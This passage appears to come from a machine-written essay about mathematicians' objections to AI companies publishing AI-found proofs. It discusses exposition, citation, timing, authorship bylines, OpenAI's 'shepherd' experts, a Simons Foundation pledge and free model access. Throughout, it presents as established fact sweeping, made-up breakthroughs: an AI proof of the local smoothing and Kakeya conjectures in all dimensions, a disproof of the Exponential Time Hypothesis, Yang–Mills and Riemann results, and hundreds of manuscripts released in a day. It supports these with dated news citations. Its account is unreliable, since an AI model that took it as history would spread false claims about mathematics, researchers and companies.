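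Terence Tao republished the association's statement on his blog, and Yicai's headline presented this as Tao criticising OpenAI by name. Tao had also republished Gowers's reasons for not signing the declaration, so his republishing a text is weak evidence that he agrees with all of it. Lü also quotes Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, who is hopeful that AI will help people explore problems they could not solve before. She wants companies to publish their work in a way that lets other researchers check, understand and continue it.

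Dana Moshkovitz's first impressions of the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture show how far OpenAI was from that. She told her husband, Aaronson, that it read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". She also complained of "name dropping of previous work" with no discussion of why it was relevant. The medallists had complained that companies left citations out. This proof had citations, but they didn't show readers where an idea came from or what the new proof did with it.

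### "Raw research data"

OpenAI tried a different approach on 26 October, when its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three results and described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand the results, and the experts had advised a separate release strategy for each one.

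The mathematical result was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991 to describe how waves focus. A wave can focus very sharply, but according to the conjecture only briefly, so it is usually much less focused. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions. That conjecture is about how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction.

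The second result disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time needed to decide whether a logical formula can be true grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers relied on this assumption to argue that other problems are hard. The third result, in physics, concerns the mathematical existence of the theory of quarks and gluons.

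#### Timing

The medallists wanted companies to leave time for a proper write-up. According to DoNews, in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), OpenAI had the local smoothing proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. It then contacted experts, and published a week later. This eight-day wait was longer than the three days OpenAI took to release the Navier–Stokes proof, but still too short to turn a difficult proof into a readable paper.

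But the experts advised OpenAI to publish the machine-written proof directly, and the Advisory Group had also asked for results as soon as possible. They had good reason, since a student halfway through a thesis on local smoothing would rather learn now that the problem is solved than in a year, when the exposition is ready. The medallists' complaint about haste does not address the needs of this student, who is better served by publishing the proof at once and explaining it later, provided that somebody does explain it.

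#### Exposition

OpenAI came close to accepting the medallists' central argument when it called the manuscripts raw data. If a correct proof still has to be converted into "scientific understanding", then the proof alone does not show that anyone has understood anything. However, the company announced the same three results as "new discoveries". It wanted credit for discoveries while meeting a lower standard of presentation, although a biologist who published a table of measurements without a paper would not normally get that credit.

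OpenAI had met a higher standard in May, when it announced that a model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. Outside mathematicians had already checked the proof and written a companion paper explaining it. By August the company was giving experts much less time. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version of one of the ten results in 2016 and had always meant to return to the problem. He writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he received the manuscript a couple of days before the release and was too busy to look at it. The shepherds are an improvement on that, but in May readers got the explanation together with the proof.

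#### Citations and credit

DoNews reports no promise from OpenAI to search the literature more carefully or to correct missing citations. Its account of the announcement names earlier researchers, including Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang, who proved the two-dimensional case of local smoothing. If DoNews took those names from OpenAI, the company did more to credit earlier work than it did in September, when its announcement left out Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The shepherds for the computer science result want their colleagues to discuss how to recognise contributions, among other questions.

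#### Passing ideas on

Those shepherds are Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams. Impagliazzo and Paturi, with Francis Zane, had proposed the hypothesis that OpenAI disproved, and OpenAI asked them to explain why it is false. They set two conditions, which OpenAI accepted: it would publish all the raw data and pay for a conference on what the result means for computer science. Five physicists and mathematicians, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, took charge of the third result.

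This is the best answer any company has given to the medallists' fear that mathematicians would stop passing their subject on to one another. At a conference, students can hear experts argue about a proof, and the experts set their own terms. But OpenAI needed eight distinguished researchers for two results. At that rate, the 372 results of 6 October would need almost 1,500. The arrangement also depends on busy people agreeing to do work that, as Bessis and Hardy both observed, their profession rarely rewards.

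The blogger Reece (2026) was impressed. In *AI-assisted science*, he expects mathematicians and scientists to become "curators who ask the right questions" and help make sense of what AI finds. He doesn't address the medallists' worry about how people will learn to judge a proof if they have never had to look for one.

Hindustan Times took the opposite view in November with the headline *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. As in the Economist headline it had repeated in September, the criticism is of OpenAI alone and of how the company works, not of whether its proofs are correct. The article may also have come from the Economist, but searches found no earlier version.

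### Money and free access

OpenAI also pledged $5 million to the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics. On 16 October, Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented the pledge as an attempt to calm mathematicians. The headline of the Italian edition named the foundation. The money could pay for many students, but OpenAI had spent millions on the Navier–Stokes effort alone.

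A month later OpenAI doubled its programme of free access to its best models, from 100,000 researchers to 200,000, according to its *Science* page. This helps with the gap between what companies and universities can afford, a concern of the Leiden Declaration. It does not address the medallists' worry about how beginners are trained, and might make that training worse if beginners use the models to skip their exercises. Free access is also a common way to win customers.

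OpenAI started a science blog the same week. *Our new blog for science* promises to publish methods, including "where a method falls short", and to discuss open questions about scientific practice. It is not yet clear whether OpenAI will publish criticism of its own conduct there.

### Who signs a proof?

The dispute over credit widened from Buckmaster to the general question of how to credit AI's work. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). The Leiden Declaration reserves credit for humans, but OpenAI was signing papers as a company, and Anthropic listed its model Claude as an author.

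OpenAI had explained its reasons in August. It argued that if a person signed a proof that came entirely from an AI system, this would mislead readers about what the system had done and what human intellectual work is. Its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts, and the company took responsibility for their correctness.

That is more honest than putting an employee's name on a proof the employee did not find. But readers normally look to an author's name to learn whose idea the proof was and who will answer for it. OpenAI's signature shows who is answerable, though a reader with a question about page 40 cannot easily put it to a corporation. Anthropic's practice shows whose idea it was. Claude can try to explain the proof, but it cannot take responsibility for a false claim or apologise to somebody whose work it failed to cite.

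The medallists were complaining about credit for earlier work, so neither byline would have satisfied them. A paper can fail to credit earlier researchers whether it is signed by OpenAI, Claude or a professor. To prevent that, somebody has to read the literature before publication, and a company makes this very hard by releasing 719 manuscripts in a day.

The figure of one half also makes it harder to describe the dispute as companies against mathematicians, because it covers ordinary papers by people who chose to use AI and disclosed it, as the Leiden Declaration recommends. It doesn't show how much the AI contributed, which could be anything from correcting a paragraph to supplying the main idea, and it leaves out authors who didn't disclose their use.

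### Did the companies stop using famous problems as tests?

AI companies did not respond to the complaint. OpenAI's physics result includes the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another Millennium Prize problem. The company found its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October, the day Euronews reported the pledge to the Simons Foundation. By 7 November Anthropic also had a disproof of the hypothesis, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), on the technology site ShiftDelete. As in September, two rival companies had worked on the same famous problem at about the same time.

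Anthropic attracted much less criticism than OpenAI, but it is hard to find anything it changed. Alpöge's November announcement about the generalised Riemann hypothesis gave a very short explanation of an enormous proof, which is close to what the medallists had described. Searches found no new policy on mathematical results from Google DeepMind either.

OpenAI's changes go beyond public relations. It consulted people who could say no, accepted conditions from some of them and agreed to pay for a conference. But all of this happens after a model has solved a problem, and the medallists object to the decision to set it the problem. The Advisory Group's first request would have changed that decision. OpenAI could have met the request by letting outside mathematicians use the model before its own staff tried it on local smoothing, but it contacted them no earlier than the day after the proof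 was finished. The declaration may also have had little to do with the changes, since OpenAI had faced complaints about its scholarship since August and had been in a public quarrel with Buckmaster since early September.
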